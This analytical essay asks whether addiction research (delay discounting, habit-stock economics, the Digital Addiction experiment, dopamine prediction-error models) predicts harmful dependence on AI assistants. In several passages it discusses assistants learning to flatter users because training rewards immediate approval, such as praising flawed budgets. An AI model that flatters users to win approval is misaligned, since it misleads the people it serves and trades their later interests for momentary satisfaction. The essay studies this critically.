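# Immediate Reward and Delayed Cost: Does Addiction Research Predict Dependence on AI Assistants Trained for User Approval?

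## The addiction pattern and the claim about AI assistants

Addictive behaviour is repeated activity, such as heavy drinking, smoking or gambling, that a person struggles to stop even though it does harm. In *Addictive Behaviors* (1988), a survey of the field for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, G. Alan Marlatt and colleagues defined it as a repetitive habit that raises the risk of disease or of personal and social problems. They added that such habits typically bring "immediate gratification (short-term reward), often coupled with delayed deleterious effects (long-term costs)". Some psychologists and psychiatrists now see a similar pattern in the use of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. One version of the argument blames training, because developers adjust assistants partly according to what users like at the moment of reading. The question is whether addiction research can predict how such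 assistants will affect their users.

The 1988 definition by Marlatt and colleagues covers more than the timing of reward and harm. It also includes that people often experience the behaviour as a "loss of control", since it continues despite their efforts to abstain or cut down, and that attempts to change usually end in relapse. It mentions no drug, and the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who quotes it in full, contrasts it with older definitions from dictionaries and the World Health Organization, which dealt mainly with drugs. Marlatt and colleagues qualify their description with "typically" and "often", so immediate reward and later harm are how addictive habits tend to look, not a test for addiction.

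Immediate reward followed by later harm would make a poor test for addiction, because so many ordinary activities fit that pattern. Someone who eats a second dessert most evenings enjoys it right away and gains weight later. A student who puts off an essay has a pleasant evening, then a bad week. Griffiths's list of activities that various researchers had called potentially addictive includes gambling, overeating, acquiring wealth and solving Rubik's Cube. A 2018 article, *Component Model of Addiction Treatment*, calls this widening of what counts as addiction "scope creep" and gives tanning, the tango and fortune telling as examples.

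Two further conditions mainly distinguish addiction from other behaviours with immediate rewards and delayed costs: the person repeatedly fails to control the behaviour, and continues it despite significant negative consequences. *Assessment of Addictive Behaviors for Relapse Prevention* (Donovan, 2005) takes both conditions from earlier work by Goodman. The dessert eater who successfully decides to stop meets neither. A chronic procrastinator who keeps failing to change and loses a degree as a result is harder to classify, so the boundary is probably gradual.

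Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Considering the Definition of Addiction* (Sussman and Sussman, 2011) drew five elements from definitions in 52 sources: doing something for its pleasant or relieving effects, preoccupation with it, temporary satiation, loss of control, and negative consequences. More than three quarters of the sources included loss of control and negative consequences. The pattern of immediate reward and delayed cost is not among the five. The paper instead uses it to explain why stopping is hard, because the immediate gratification stands out in a person's mind more than the later adverse effects. Leaving the pattern out of the definition seems right, since it could be a cause of many lesser failings as well as addiction.

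Not everyone agrees that addiction involves loss of control. Sussman and Sussman report the view that people with addictions just have very strong desires and choose to act on them, since many plan carefully to get what they want and many stop when they have enough reason to. Griffiths, in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, also questions whether addiction always leads to loss of control, and his list of six components of addiction, which includes tolerance, withdrawal and relapse, omits it. But without some such condition, anyone who uses something heavily, likes it and accepts the downsides would count as an addict, and the word would lose most of its usefulness as a warning.

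### Addiction, dependence and reliance

Discussions of AI assistants often confuse reliance, dependence and addiction. Reliance means using a tool for tasks one would otherwise do oneself or ask others to do. An accountant who has ChatGPT draft her routine letters relies on it, and this may be entirely good for her. Dependence is a state in which a person feels or functions worse without something. The accountant has become dependent if, when the service goes down, she can no longer start a letter and frets until it returns. Addiction is repeated behaviour that a person cannot control and continues despite serious harm. An example is a man who talks to a chatbot until four every morning, has lost a job over it, and has deleted and reinstalled the app three times.

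Dependence and addiction can each occur without the other. A daily coffee drinker who gets a headache on a day without coffee is dependent but may not have lost control over their coffee drinking. Sussman and Sussman describe cocaine as highly addictive, although researchers think it lacks strong physical withdrawal symptoms of the kind that alcohol causes. A survey in which many people say they would miss their assistant is therefore evidence of dependence at most, because it doesn't show whether any of them has tried to stop and failed.

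### How an assistant learns from scores

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to calculate a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next in the text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers first set the model's adjustable numbers by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of existing writing.

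A model fresh from that stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further with scores. The model writes several replies to the same request, each reply receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call the score the training signal. It may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of computer code runs. It may also be an approval signal, which is someone's judgement of a reply they have just read, or an engagement signal, which is based on use, such as how long a conversation lasts or whether the user returns the next day. Suppose users show an assistant business plans with flawed budgets, and some replies praise the plan while others point out the flaw. If praise earns more thumbs-up, training on thumbs-up will make praise more likely, even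 if nobody at the company wants the assistant to flatter users.

### The claim and its two versions

Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, researchers in psychology and computing, make the more cautious version of the claim in their viewpoint paper *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (2025). They base their argument on the product's features. ChatGPT responds seriously to every question, refers back to earlier conversations and helps people do things well, so using it feels personally relevant and absorbing, and users may lose track of time. It also offers something like company. The relationship is one-sided, but it takes far less effort than friendship and brings few disappointments, and Yankouskaya and her colleagues suggest that some people may come to prefer it.

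Yankouskaya and colleagues' argument about work is closer to the classic addiction pattern. Instant answers reward asking and may lower a person's patience with slower methods. Finishing tasks quickly is satisfying, so people take on more of them and then need the assistant to keep up. They expect a similar spiral with decisions, in which people who hand over more choices lose confidence in their own judgement and then hand over even more. In each case, the gain is immediate and the loss builds slowly. They point out that the subject is hard to study because benefits could appear immediately while harms develop later, and because traits such as perfectionism or neuroticism might produce both.

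The paper is a call for research, and most of its evidence comes from neighbouring subjects: internet use, the attachment of audiences to television and radio personalities, and the use of AI in medical decisions. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet determined whether people form such attachments to ChatGPT, or whether the attachments would turn into dependency. They add that relying on it for companionship does not in itself lead to addiction. They use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without formal diagnostic criteria. In the terms set out above, their hypothesis is mostly about dependence, and some of what they call functional dependence, such as having the assistant draft emails or translate text, is only reliance.

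Training plays little part in their argument. Fast answers and constant availability would please users however the developer trained the model. In one of their examples, a user who believes that remote work lowers productivity asks why it does, gets a list of reasons, then asks a similar question and gets more, which strengthens the belief. A model that had learned to please would behave this way, but so would one that simply answered the question as asked, and a search engine might return much the same material.

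*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (*Psychiatric Times*, September 2025) goes much further, comparing AI companies with drug cartels. The commentary, published in an American trade publication for psychiatrists, argues that both hook customers young, but that AI companies have the better business because their product is legal and its market is much larger. It likens free access to chatbots to a dealer's free samples in the schoolyard, with homework help as the way in. Like drugs, it argues, chatbots serve many people well for recreation or performance but draw some, especially the young and the vulnerable, into harmful compulsive use.

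The commentary claims that maximising engagement is the highest priority of chatbot programming, which would settle a large part of the case if it were true. But the only source cited in that paragraph is a marketing company's article on chatbot engagement rates, which is weak evidence about how OpenAI or any other developer trains a model. Much of the rest is also assertion. The commentary calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure", yet it also finds very few systematic studies and considers it far too early for a diagnosis of chatbot addiction. It interprets users' anger at a new version of ChatGPT, which had features meant to reduce dependence and screen time, as withdrawal. That may be true of some users, but people also get angry when a company changes a product they liked, so anger alone isn't enough to show withdrawal.

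Even if these objections are right, psychiatrists may well see patients who use chatbots compulsively and suffer for it. The commentary's advice to ask about chatbot use when new symptoms appear is sensible whether or not the cartel comparison holds. But the argument from training is about what causes compulsive use, and we can't tell the cause from a patient's behavior alone.

### Four links and two learners

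For training to produce addiction, or even harmful dependence, four things have to be true together:

1. The training signal gives higher scores to replies that please the user at once.
2. Training on that signal produces a model that behaves accordingly, and is more flattering, more agreeable or harder to leave than it would otherwise have been.
3. Repeated use of such a model builds wanting, which is the drive to seek an experience again, or weakens the user's control over use.
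4. The costs to the user come later, and the signal does not count them.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Training might produce a model that flatters users, but they might tire of it after two weeks and never become addicted. People might also lose control over their use of an assistant that wasn't trained to please them, as people do with card games that no one optimised. That would be harmful, but changing the training signal might do little to fix it.

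The last link depends on what researchers call the horizon of a signal, meaning how far into the future it counts consequences. A thumbs-up given ten seconds after reading a response cannot reflect a friendship that fades over the following year. A longer horizon does not guarantee safety. A signal based on whether the user comes back tomorrow has a longer horizon than a thumbs-up, but it counts every return as a success, even when the user keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it.

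The chain also contains two learners, the user and the model, and the comparison with drugs is weakest here. Heroin does not change in response to the people who take it, but a model learns from users' reactions through training, while users learn from its replies. A person's habits shift from day to day, while a developer typically pools many people's reactions and uses them to train a later version. One person's taste for praise can therefore affect the replies a stranger receives months later. A slot machine maker who studies players and adjusts the next machine is a closer parallel than a drug dealer.

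The findings of addiction research might apply directly to users, who have the kind of brain the research is about, if using an assistant is enough like gambling or drinking. They apply to the model at best by analogy, since it learns from scores in a computer rather than from reward in a brain. The claim about users doesn't depend on that analogy, because a model can learn to please users without being addicted to anything.

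Immediate reward and delayed cost also describe eating dessert and putting off an essay, so this pattern alone does not show that AI assistants are addictive. To predict dependence, addiction research must yield testable predictions that differ from those of the simpler explanation that people use assistants a lot because they are useful. Suppose experimenters randomly assign people to heavy or light use for several weeks. If use is addictive, the heavy users should afterwards want the assistant more than the light users do, and should more often break limits they have set for themselves. If the assistant is merely useful, people's use should rise and fall with the work they have to do. A 2025 review, *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions*, notes that the rewarding effects of addictive behaviours may fade while the behaviours become more habitual.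 Researchers could therefore also test whether people use an assistant more and more while enjoying it less, which would fit addiction and be hard to explain by usefulness alone.

Some predictions that sound like addiction research can be made from the training procedure alone. For example, a model trained on users' immediate approval will probably please them more today, but serve them worse over a month, than a copy trained on their judgement a month later. Addiction research could add predictions about which users lose control, after how much use, and how often those who quit go back.

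According to the Psychiatric Times commentary, only a small percentage of people ever become addicted to drugs. If dependence on AI assistants were similarly rare, a trial of ordinary users could find almost no average effect even though a few participants were seriously harmed, and a trial of a few hundred people might include too few such cases to detect.

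## Immediate rewards, later costs and habit

Addiction researchers describe the pull of an immediate reward with a short formula for delay discounting, which is the fall in the present value of an outcome as it moves further into the future. They usually measure it with money. Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, give the example of a choice between $40 today and $200 in six months. By raising or lowering the smaller sum, the experimenter finds the amount at which a person doesn't mind which she gets. Repeating this for several delays gives a curve, which is usually close to a hyperbola:

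V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The constant k differs between people, and a higher k means that a reward loses value faster with delay. According to Robles (2011), Rachlin and two colleagues showed in 1991 that people discount hypothetical sums of money in this way.

The formula predicts that people will change their minds as a reward comes close, which psychologists call a preference reversal. If k is 0.1 per day and a person can have 60 now or 100 in ten days, the 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 1) = 50, so she takes the 60. If both rewards are twenty days further away, the 60 is worth 60 / (1 + 2) = 20 and the 100 is worth 100 / (1 + 3) = 25, so she prefers to wait. The two values are equal when the smaller reward is five days away. After that she prefers the 60, although neither reward has changed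 and she has learned nothing new.

Impatience alone does not cause reversals. If every day of delay took the same 7% off a reward's value, 100 in ten days would be worth 48, and the person would again take the 60. But twenty days earlier she would have valued the smaller reward at 14 and the larger at 11, so she would have planned to take the 60 all along. With the hyperbola, k determines whether and when the reversal comes. At k = 0.05 she waits for the 100 even when she could have the 60 immediately, because the 100 is still worth 67 to her. At k = 1 she switches to the 60 two weeks before it is due.

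A student deciding whether to write her own essay faces much the same choice. If an assistant writes a passable essay on the night it is due, she gets a free evening, which is worth 60 to her. Writing it herself would prepare her for an exam ten days later, which is worth 100. When her teacher sets the essay twenty days before the deadline, she sincerely plans to write it. With k at 0.1, the two options are equally attractive to her five days before the deadline, and on the night it is due she has the assistant write it.

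The example holds only if the learning is worth more than the evening, which often isn't true. An older brother who writes well would tempt the student just as much, so the example doesn't depend on how the developer trained the assistant.

*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025), a review in behavioural neuroscience, uses a thought experiment to show how much timing matters. If heroin caused shame and isolation immediately and the high came only the next day, users would find it easier to stop. The review distinguishes this kind of temptation from automatic behaviour. Someone who drives to her old office by mistake turns round when she notices, whereas a relapsing smoker on her way to buy cigarettes carries on knowingly. Opening a chatbot without thinking is automatic, but a student who hesitates for an hour before handing her essay to one has given in to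 temptation.

Economists often use a simpler formula for present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Each u is the satisfaction a person gets in one period, starting with the present. The number δ, just below 1, represents ordinary patience, and β, also below 1, further reduces the value of all future satisfaction. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2002) describes such people as having a higher discount rate between this period and the next than between later periods. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.99 per day, the later 100 is worth 45 on the night of the essay, so the student takes the 60. Twenty days before, the later reward is worth 37 to her and the earlier one 25, so she plans to wait. Unlike in the hyperbolic version, she keeps to her plan until the evening itself.

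Her response depends on whether she expects to give in. If she knows her own β, she does expect to, and might ask a friend to change her password. If she thinks her β is 1, she expects to resist and is surprised every time she gives in. Economists call the first kind of person sophisticated and the second naive, and most people are probably somewhere in between.

### Do people with addictions discount more steeply?

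On average, people with addictive behaviours discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people do, though the difference is modest. In *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior*, MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues (2011) combined 64 comparisons from 46 studies with 56,013 participants. Each compared a group with some addictive behaviour, such as smoking or heavy drinking, with a control group. They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Across all the comparisons, d was 0.15. It rose to 0.58 without a few large surveys that had measured discounting with a handful of questions. It was 0.61 in clinical samples and 0.45 in the others.

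A d of 0.58 means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one with the addictive behaviour will discount more steeply about 66% of the time. That is clearly better than chance but not useful for diagnosis. MacKillop and colleagues removed the large surveys after seeing that their results differed, which calls for some caution. The decision still looks reasonable by the usual methodological standards, because one of those surveys used a single question about £75 to compare daily drinkers with everyone else, and many people who drink daily aren't addicted to alcohol.

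Later reviews also link steep discounting to addiction, but the link is weaker for the behaviours closest to using an assistant. In a 2017 review in the journal *Addiction*, Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between steep discounting and measures of how much people used or how severe their addiction was, which means discounting accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. For behaviours that involve no drug, Weinsztok and colleagues found a d of 0.82 for gambling disorder and 0.89 for internet gaming disorder, although a single study had inflated the gaming figure. For problematic use of the internet and smartphones, d was 0.16, based on six comparisons, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If heavy use of assistants is more like smartphone use than gambling, a person's k will be a weak predictor of her risk.

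Questions about money may also be a poor measure of how steeply people discount other rewards. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* concludes from earlier experiments that people discount the drug they use, whether cigarettes, heroin, cocaine or alcohol, more steeply than cash. Likewise, a student who is willing to wait for money could still be impatient to finish an essay.

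These comparisons don't show what causes what. Steep discounters may be more likely to become addicted, years of use may make people discount more steeply, or something else, such as poverty, may cause both. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* reports a study that followed people for a year. The analysis gave a 99% probability that steeper discounting at the start predicted more symptoms of substance addiction at the end, but the effect was small. For addictions that don't involve a substance, the probability was 72%, where 50% would mean no evidence either way. Many participants already had a disorder, so the study is more relevant to how addictions progress than to how they begin.

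For assistants, it matters a great deal whether steep discounting leads to heavy use or results from it. If it leads to heavy use, impatient people will rely on assistants most, whatever the developer does. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that assistants could instead make patient people impatient. A randomised trial of heavy against light use could distinguish these possibilities if it measured the discount rate, k, before and after.

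### How past use raises present demand

Discounting does not explain why use grows. A student with a fixed k faces the same choice with every essay and should make the same decision in December as in September. Economists therefore add a habit stock, the accumulated effect of past use that raises the desire for present use:

S(next) = (1 − d)S + use

In each period, a share d of the stock fades and new use adds to what remains. (This d is not Cohen's d.) Suppose someone uses an assistant for an hour a day and d is 0.1. Her stock is 1 after the first day, 1.9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. It levels off near 10, where the amount that fades each day equals the amount she adds. If she then stops for a week, it falls to 4.8.

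The stock matters only if it affects later use. Suppose she would use the assistant for half an hour a day with no history, and each unit of stock adds 0.05 hours to her daily use. Use and stock then raise each other until her use levels off at an hour a day, twice its starting level. If each unit adds 0.12 hours, which is more than the 0.1 of each unit that fades daily, her use keeps rising until it reaches the limit set by the length of the day.

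Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, built a theory of addiction on a continuous version of this equation. Their consumer has no present bias. She knows that using a harmful good today adds to her stock and that the stock will reduce her future well-being and earnings, so she counts the later damage as part of the price. A larger stock makes the next dose more attractive, but it also makes the later damage from that dose worse. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later. This happens when the attraction grows faster than the damage. In simplified notation, the condition is:

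(r + 2d) × a > b

Here *a* is how strongly the stock raises the value of another dose, *b* is how quickly the damage mounts as the stock grows, and *r* is the rate at which she discounts the future. A high *r* makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more susceptible to harmful addictions. But a patient person can also meet it if *a* is large enough.

The definition is very broad. Becker and Murphy include jogging and religion, and they allow for beneficial addictions, in which past use makes later life better. Someone who uses an assistant more because she has learned to use it well would also count as addicted, even if she hasn't lost control or been harmed. That is too broad a use of the word, although the equation may still describe her use correctly.

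Becker and Murphy's theory is more informative about strong addictions, which have a tipping point. People whose stock of past use starts above that point use more and more, while those who start below it gradually stop, so few people use a little. Becker and Murphy say that cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern, while the amount people drink varies more evenly because alcohol isn't addictive for many of them. The theory also implies that a temporary shock, such as divorce or unemployment, can start a lasting addiction, and that people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly.

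In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated a habit stock from two sets of short-video app usage records. Earlier watching in a session raised the apparent value of the next video for about five to seven minutes on average, after which fatigue set in. Records from Taobao, a shopping site, showed almost no such effect. However, the researchers inferred value partly from how much of each video people watched. People who are enjoying themselves finish more videos and stay longer, so the rise may reflect enjoyment rather than habit. The study also measured changes over minutes, which are very different from a habit that builds over months.

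Becker and Murphy's consumer always carries out her plans, so she can't lose control in the way most definitions of addiction require. Gruber and Köszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, kept the habit stock and added present bias. They found that smokers responded to cigarette tax rises that their state had passed but not yet brought into force, which shows that smokers look ahead. But they also point out that smokers underestimate how hard it will be to quit and look for devices to help them quit, which someone who always kept to her plans would not need.

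Present-biased smokers would still respond to future taxes as Becker and Murphy's model predicts, so those responses can't show which theory is right. But the theories lead to different advice on taxes. In Becker and Murphy's model, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the costs smokers impose on other people. If smokers are present-biased, a tax can also offset the harm they do to their future selves, which Gruber and Köszegi estimated justified at least another dollar of tax per pack.

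Rising chatbot use is similarly ambiguous. It could reflect a rational habit, a present-biased one, or an assistant that gets better every few months. To detect present bias, researchers need to know what people had planned to do, or whether they want help sticking to their plans.

### The Digital Addiction experiment

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured habit and self-control separately in one experiment. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers grouped all six as social media.

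To test for habit, Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants to use social media less. For three weeks, these participants earned the equivalent of $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use, up to $150 in total. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used social media 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Without a habit, their use should have returned immediately to the control group's level.

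Allcott and colleagues had announced the bonus three weeks before it began. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that participants would start cutting down immediately, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Participants barely cut down early. Their response was 12% of what the model predicted for people who fully took the habit into account, and it may have been zero. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects. They seem to have known about the habit but not acted on that knowledge, unlike the smokers who responded to taxes in advance.

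To test for self-control problems, a separate randomization gave 60% of participants the option of setting daily time limits on their own apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most participants could not override them immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks. People who trust themselves to follow their plans have little reason to pay for such a restriction, so participants seem to have anticipated their self-control problems. They did not anticipate them fully, since the control group kept underestimating its future use by about 4%.

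To turn these results into a share of total use, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model with a habit stock and a temptation term. The temptation term makes consumers act in the moment as if each hour of use were worth more than they had judged beforehand, which has effects similar to those of β. In the fitted model, removing temptation would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than double the 22-minute reduction from the limits, because excess use today adds to the habit stock and so raises use tomorrow.

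That 31% is less certain than the raw effects because it depends on how the model represents demand and the fading of habits, although most of the alternatives tested gave larger figures. The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The 31% is also an average, and participants varied widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

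Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation plus self-control problems, a definition that does not require serious harm. Someone who watches twenty minutes more YouTube than he intended can meet it, but few clinicians would call him an addict. The bonus raised participants' well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, but it had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The 31% estimate is therefore best read as the share of use that people would have preferred to avoid, and that use may have done many of them little harm.

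### Students choosing between AI and money

Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, applied a method from drug research to AI assistants. They asked 420 students in Bogotá, all frequent users, to make hypothetical choices between keeping access to tools such as ChatGPT and receiving money for going without them for one, two or four weeks. The money would arrive either immediately or after three months, and the offer rose in five steps from 10,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.40) to 100,000 (about $24). The crossover point is the sum at which a student switches from access to money, and a higher one should mean that the student values access more.

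The students also completed a 32-item dependence scale, which Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues had adapted from a social media addiction scale. The average score was about 64 out of 160, roughly what someone would get by answering "rarely" to every item. Scores were almost unrelated to the value students placed on access, with a correlation of −0.05. Taken at face value, the low average is evidence against widespread dependence, and the near-zero correlation suggests that people who value an assistant highly are no more dependent on it than others.

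The crossover points themselves look wrong, however:

| Access given up | Mean crossover, money now (pesos) | Mean crossover, money in three months (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 3,476 | 2,405 |
| Two weeks | 2,381 | 2,119 |
| Four weeks | 1,667 | 1,595 |

Every average is well below 10,000 pesos, the smallest sum on offer, so many students must have scored zero. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues don't explain what a zero means. The averages also fall as the period without ChatGPT gets longer. The researchers suggest that students value assistants for immediate use and care less about losing them for longer periods. That seems unlikely, because anyone who gives up ChatGPT for four weeks also gives it up for the first week.

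A scoring problem would explain the figures better. The published averages and standard deviations are exactly what would result if every student had scored either 0 or 10,000. For one week with immediate payment, 146 of the 420 students would have scored 10,000. If those are the students who accepted the smallest offer, the odd pattern disappears. About 35% would sell one week of access for $2.40, 24% would sell two weeks and 17% would sell four, which would mean that students valued longer access more. Fewer would accept when the money came three months later, as delay discounting predicts. This is an inference from the published numbers, and only the original answers could confirm it.

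If it is right, the correlation of −0.05 means very little. A student who would take $6 for a week without AI and one who would refuse $24 would have the same score, although they value access very differently. Higher scores would also mean that a student valued access less. The low dependence scores don't rely on the crossover points, so this problem would not affect them, though the usual doubts about self-ratings still apply.

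The same method gave more sensible crossover points in an earlier study, *Social media sites users' choice between utilitarian and informational reinforcers* (Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrío and colleagues, 2023), in which 311 students chose between money and 5, 15 or 45 minutes of social media. The average crossover points were all above the smallest offer and were higher when the money came a week later, but they were almost uncorrelated with scores on an addiction scale. Perhaps the method measures dependence badly, or perhaps people can value something highly without being addicted to it, as a carpenter values his saw.

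Hypothetical money may be a smaller problem. *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention* cites several studies in which people discounted real and imaginary money in much the same way. But giving up ChatGPT for a month is harder to imagine than waiting for $100, and a student may not know what she would miss. More importantly, the Bogotá students made all their choices at the same time. To detect present bias, the experimenter would have to ask about the same evening twice, well in advance and again when it arrived.

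### What the models predict for assistants

If assistants tempt people as the discounting formulas describe, users will plan to do more of their own work than they end up doing, and they will depart from their plans near the deadline. Some will want a way to limit their own use. Delaying the assistant's output should also reduce the temptation, even if the work is just as good. If the student had to wait ten days for the essay, she would value it at 30 tonight and the learning at 50, so she would write it herself. Someone who uses an assistant only because it does the job better would plan to use it and then do so.

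A different test, based on the habit stock, is to have people use an assistant less for a few weeks. If their use is habitual, it should stay below its old level for a while afterwards, as happened after the social media bonus. If they use the assistant only when their work calls for it, their use should return as soon as the work does. A lasting drop would not by itself show harm, because people might have learned other ways to work during those weeks. The stock could also grow without any craving. A student who never writes her own essays gets worse at writing them, which makes the assistant more attractive next time. She would then be dependent on it, though perhaps without any loss of control.

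If assistants were strongly addictive in Becker and Murphy's sense, people would tend towards either heavy use or almost none. This split alone would be weak evidence of addiction, because programmers and gardeners, for example, have very different amounts of work to give a chatbot. A split among people with the same job would be stronger evidence, especially if light users became heavy users during a few stressful weeks and remained heavy users afterwards.

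In these models, training for approval would increase the immediate reward. Suppose praise raises the value of tonight's essay from 60 to 70 while the value of the later learning stays at 100. With k at 0.1, the student starts to prefer the assistant thirteen days ahead instead of five. But a better essay could have the same effect, so greater use can't show that flattery is to blame. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people use in the moment but would choose in advance not to have, from features that are merely engaging. An experimenter could offer users a flattering or a blunt assistant for the coming week and let them switch at any time. If many chose the blunt one on Sunday but had switched by Wednesday, flattery would look like a temptation. If they chose the flattering one on Sunday too, present bias would not explain its appeal, even if the flattery harmed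 them later.

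## Reward learning in the brain

Economists infer the habit stock from behaviour, and their models don't specify what it consists of. Neuroscience suggests that learned expectations are part of it. The brain learns how much reward to expect from a cue or an action, and those expectations help determine what a person does next. Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain brain cells release to influence other cells.

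*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fell almost silent exactly when the juice would have come.

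If the cells simply registered pleasure, they should have kept firing at the juice. Schultz and colleagues argued that they signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The formula comes from a method for training machines that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(now) is the future reward it was expecting, and V(next) is the future reward it expects from the situation it has just entered. The number γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. After each step, the animal adjusts V(now) by a fraction of δ.

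Suppose the juice is worth 1, the fraction is a half, γ is 1 and nothing follows the juice. The first time, the monkey expects nothing, so δ is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. The second time, δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After ten drops of juice, the value is 0.999 and δ is almost zero. The formula also explains the other two observations. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the reward the monkey expects rises from 0 to 1, so δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice then does not arrive, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

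### Does dopamine signal only prediction errors?

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes this as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. There is also causal evidence. A rat that already expects food after a light normally learns nothing about a sound added later, because the food is no surprise, an effect psychologists call blocking. When researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine cells, the rats did learn about the added cue.

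Dopamine also behaves in ways that the formula does not predict. Its level climbs as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* identified a separate dopamine signal in mice that strengthens repeated actions whether or not they are rewarded. That signal could not teach mice to seek rewards by itself, but it helped stabilize learned responses, which closely resembles habit.

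Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that heard the tone about once a minute needed 94 rewards on average to learn this, while mice that heard it every ten minutes needed only 9. Both groups took about the same total time to learn, so the first group's extra rewards did not speed up its learning. The pattern held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but with gaps of an hour the mice learned more slowly than the pattern predicted.

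Burke and colleagues explain this with a different model, in which a reward prompts the animal to learn what came before it. Other researchers dispute that model, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends it against one of their experiments. Experiments with mice and sugar water don't establish that the timing rule applies to people using chatbots. If it did, fifty quick replies in an hour might build no more of a habit than five, and counting messages would be a poor way to measure exposure. But learning levelled off in these mice too, and both groups eventually licked about equally often in response to the tone.

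### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug interfered with the error signal itself. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, however well the user expects its effects. Redish represented this as a surge, D, that learning cannot remove:

δ = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, and D

In the table below, an ordinary reward and a drug are both worth 1, and the drug also adds a surge of 0.1. The surge is four times as large as in Redish's simulations so that its effect shows sooner. The other numbers are the same as in the juice example.

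| Times received | Ordinary reward: δ | Ordinary reward: value afterwards | Drug: δ | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.83 |

For the first few doses, the drug looks like a slightly better reward. After that, its value rises by 0.05 with every dose, without limit. This continued rise depends on the assumption that δ cannot fall below D. If the surge only made the drug more rewarding, the user would learn to expect 1.1 and the value would settle there.

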